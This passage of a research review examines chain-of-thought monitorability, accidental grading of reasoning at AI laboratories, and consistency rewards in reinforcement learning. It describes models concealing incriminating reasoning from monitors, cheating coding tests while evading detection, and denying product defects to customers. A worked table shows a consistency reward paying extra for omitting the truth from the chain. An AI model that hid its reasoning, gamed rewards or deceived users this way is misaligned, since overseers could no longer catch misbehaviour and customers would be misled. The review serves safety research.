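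The study also gives some reason for caution about causal importance. To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation did so in 54.3%. Gradient-based measures also ranked Qwen3-8B higher. The measure most like causal importance, which tracks how far the answer's probabilities shift when the model can't use its chain, ranked the DeepSeek model higher. Two models are too few to settle this, and acknowledging a hint isn't the same as depending on the chain. Still, the reversal suggests that a low causal-importance score may mean only that the model found the question easy.

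## Whether written reasoning should be rewarded at all

Developers also read chains of thought, usually with the help of a second model, to catch a model that is cheating or deceiving someone. Monitorability is the degree to which this works. It requires less than faithfulness, because a chain can leave out some causes of an answer and still reveal the misbehaviour. Some researchers think any reward on the chain puts monitorability at risk, which would count against inconsistency rewards however accurate their detectors are. Others think the risk depends on what the reward reinforces.

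### The argument against grading the chain

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A monitor that reads the chain can catch misbehaviour only if the chain reveals it.
2. A model can often misbehave without writing about it.
3. A grader that reads the chain will tend to score it lower if it describes misbehaviour.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for the score.
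5. Training can therefore remove the description and leave the misbehaviour, especially if the misbehaviour itself earns reward.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* notes that, for example, rewarding chains of thought for aligned behaviour could lead a model to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. Research from 2025 found that such pressure can lead to concealment.

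Step 2 is weakest on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. There may be fewer such tasks in future, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve what models can do without a chain of thought. The main dispute is over step 3, because a grader could score some property of the chain that is unrelated to misbehaviour.

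### What the laboratories do

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models. In September 2026, it published early guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning under these guidelines. The judge in R1-Reward and the classifier in CORA both read the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, so neither method would comply.

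The policy has been hard to follow. OpenAI found that it had accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts, and in OpenAI's separate experiments, nearly all with more affected samples, the tested properties of the chains did not change. But the review describes damage that this evidence could miss. If 0.1% of the affected chains mentioned power-seeking goals and the grader marked down only those, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its average monitorability score stayed the same. Those chains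 would make up about 15 rollouts in a million (the review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip). The review considers such suppression plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood's review, 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exposed the chain of thought. An earlier Redwood post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, says that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on monitorability, so protecting it was not a top priority.

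*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, is the closest thing to a joint position, and it is milder than OpenAI's rule. It asks frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but its summary doesn't call for a ban on rewarding chains of thought.

### Where an inconsistency reward falls

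An inconsistency reward doesn't penalize descriptions of misbehaviour as such, so whether step 3 applies depends on the chain.

If a model actually uses its chain of thought to solve the problem, the consistency and correctness rewards favour the same outputs. The consistency reward then mostly removes slips, and the main danger is that the detector flags expressed doubt or self-correction as contradiction.

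A post-hoc justification that already matches its answer earns the reward without having to change. If it doesn't match, the reward can remove useful evidence. In the traffic-cone example from the CORA study, a reader could tell from the mismatch that the answer hadn't come from the written reasoning. After CORA, the reasoning matched the answer, so the chain no longer gave that warning and was less informative, even though no deception was involved.

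For a model with something to hide, the effect depends on whether the output itself is deceptive. Suppose that a customer-support model earns an outcome reward of 1 for denying a product's fault and 0 for admitting it. R1-Reward's formula, without the format term, would give these rewards:

| Reasoning | Reply | Outcome-only reward | With consistency reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says the product is faulty | Admits the fault | 0 | 0 |
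| Says the product is faulty | Denies the fault | 1 | 1 |
| Says the product is fine | Denies the fault | 1 | 1.5 |

Under the outcome-only reward, a model is not penalized for writing the truth in its chain of thought. The consistency reward adds half a point for leaving the truth out, which rewards the concealment that the argument predicts. The consistency reward therefore makes the lying caused by the outcome reward harder to catch.

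The reverse can happen when the misbehaviour is visible in the output. The coding models that Jia and colleagues trained cheated by submitting a table of expected results. A consistency reward would favour a chain of thought that openly plans the table over one that describes ordinary debugging, because only the first matches the submitted program.

The verdict also depends on what the judge is instructed to compare. If the support model's chain ends with "I will tell the customer there is no fault", a judge that compares only this last decision with the reply will find them consistent, while one that compares the reply with the chain's statements about the product will find them inconsistent. These are predictions from the formula. R1-Reward, CORA and SPRING were trained on images, mathematics and puzzles, where there was little to conceal, so their results can't show whether these predictions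 are correct.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer the best evidence that a reward on the chain can help. Their method rewards a chain for being informative about the output that follows it. For each question x, the model samples n chains z with their outputs o, as in GRPO. The program then works out how probable each output would have been after every chain in the group:

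rᵢ = [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average over k of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))] / length of oᵢ

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the output. For example, a group might have two rollouts, whose one-token answers are A and B. If A has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and A's rollout gets a reward of log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If A has a probability of 0.9 after both chains, the reward is 0, because A's own chain made it no more likely than the other chain did.

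*GRPO-CARE* also compares probabilities within a group, but it rewards only correct answers. This reward needs neither reference answers nor a judge, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. A model could still raise the reward by inventing a private code between its chains and outputs. To discourage this, a second term penalizes changes in which outputs follow a given chain. The method also concentrates on the least informative chains, so the average can't rise just because good chains improve.

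Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models deliberately made to have chains of thought that were harder to monitor. One was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to pass visible tests by cheating while evading a monitor. Another was GPT-OSS-120B, fine-tuned on synthetic documents until it concealed product defects from customers.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
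| Coding: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheating programs that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: honest programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support: replies that deny a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Without the second term it caught 54.5%, but also wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest programs. Much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than more candid reasoning, since the coding model shifted towards reasoning chains that had already led to correct code.

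The method also helped models that had not been degraded. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from part of a chain whether the response would be unsafe. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a summary of the paper, add that chains and outputs agreed more often across settings. In these experiments, rewarding the chain improved both consistency and monitorability, which is evidence against the claim that any such reward must do harm.

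A judge-based consistency reward would not necessarily do the same. In the support example, a false chain that makes the denial more likely could also earn this reward, but training reduced both the denials and the concealment. One difference is that Anwar and colleagues used no outcome reward during this stage, so the model wasn't rewarded for continuing to lie. They caution that their gains may not carry over to monitoring failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

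The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. The measure was the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. For a model trained to write shorter chains, this share rose from 37.4% to 41.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

### What ordinary training does to monitorability

The chain still changes during training when graders don't see it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked monitorability during GRPO that rewarded only accuracy and format. They planted hints in questions, had another model monitor the chains, and multiplied the share of positive cases the monitor caught by the share of negative cases it cleared. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

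According to their account, earlier studies, including *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), had found that monitorability often improves early in such training and then stalls or declines. They found the same pattern in most tests, but its size depended on the training data:

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
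| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated, because Xiong and colleagues took the best score within the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores will usually exceed the starting point. This inflates the differences between kinds of data less. Adding a stage of instruction-following data after the other kinds raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but the runs with the added stage also trained for longer, 1,200 steps instead of 800.

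Monitorability was only loosely related to accuracy. It rose as the model's outputs became less varied and attention to the prompt increased, while attention from the answer to the reasoning was, if anything, lower in the more monitorable models. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give a "false sense of monitorability", in which a chain mentions the hint but the answer doesn't depend on the chain. A second test, in which they altered the end of a chain and checked whether the answer changed to match, partly eases that concern. The results tracked monitorability on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but less reliably for the smaller model.

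The findings on length seem to conflict. Raising the limit on response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens during training lowered the distilled model's average score from 0.36 to 0.29, but Anwar and colleagues found that rewarding shorter chains made GPT-OSS-120B less monitorable. The models and measures differ, and the distilled model's lower score is close to what coin-flipping would give, so the GPT-OSS-120B result probably deserves more weight. A limit also only cuts off long outputs, whereas a reward for shorter chains favours leaving out steps even when there is room for them.

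Rewards on outputs can also affect the chain indirectly. Redwood notes in its review that this spillover and supervised training on outputs from earlier models may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. In its November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. A ban on grading chains would remove only one of the things that make models harder to monitor.

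### Partial answers

Rewarding consistency only when the answer is correct, as R1-Reward and the groupwise ranking method do, does little against concealment, because a program that passes the tests by cheating counts as correct. The length reward that Anwar and colleagues studied also depended on correctness, yet after 200 steps GPT-OSS-120B's monitorability on GPQA Diamond had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

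A narrower check would compare only the last step of the chain with the answer. The grader wouldn't receive the earlier steps, so it couldn't penalize the model for what it wrote there. But GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so training would still change the earlier steps. Applying the consistency advantage only to the last step's tokens might limit this. None of the consistency-reward studies measured how either version affects monitorability.

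VeriCoT moves the check into the supervised data, so no grader scores the model's own rollouts. Feng and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy and logical validity, but not concealment. Redwood's review warns that if an earlier model wrote the supervised examples, its successor may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. A reader commented on the review that supervised chains might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the model that wrote them was monitorable.

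The most cautious choice is to use the detector only for evaluation. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a judge for this purpose in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). It scores whether a person can follow the chain of thought and whether the chain contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output, so that developers can track the effects of their design decisions. The judge passed basic checks on deliberately degraded chains, but the researchers say it can't replace tests against models that try to evade monitoring. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

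A detector used this way can show that a training run has gone wrong, as GPT-5's labels did for CORA's outcome-only baselines, but it doesn't make any chain more consistent. Developers can respond by changing the data or the outcome reward. If they keep choosing whichever version scores best, they select for chains the detector scores highly, but choosing among a few checkpoints does this far more weakly than rewarding every rollout.
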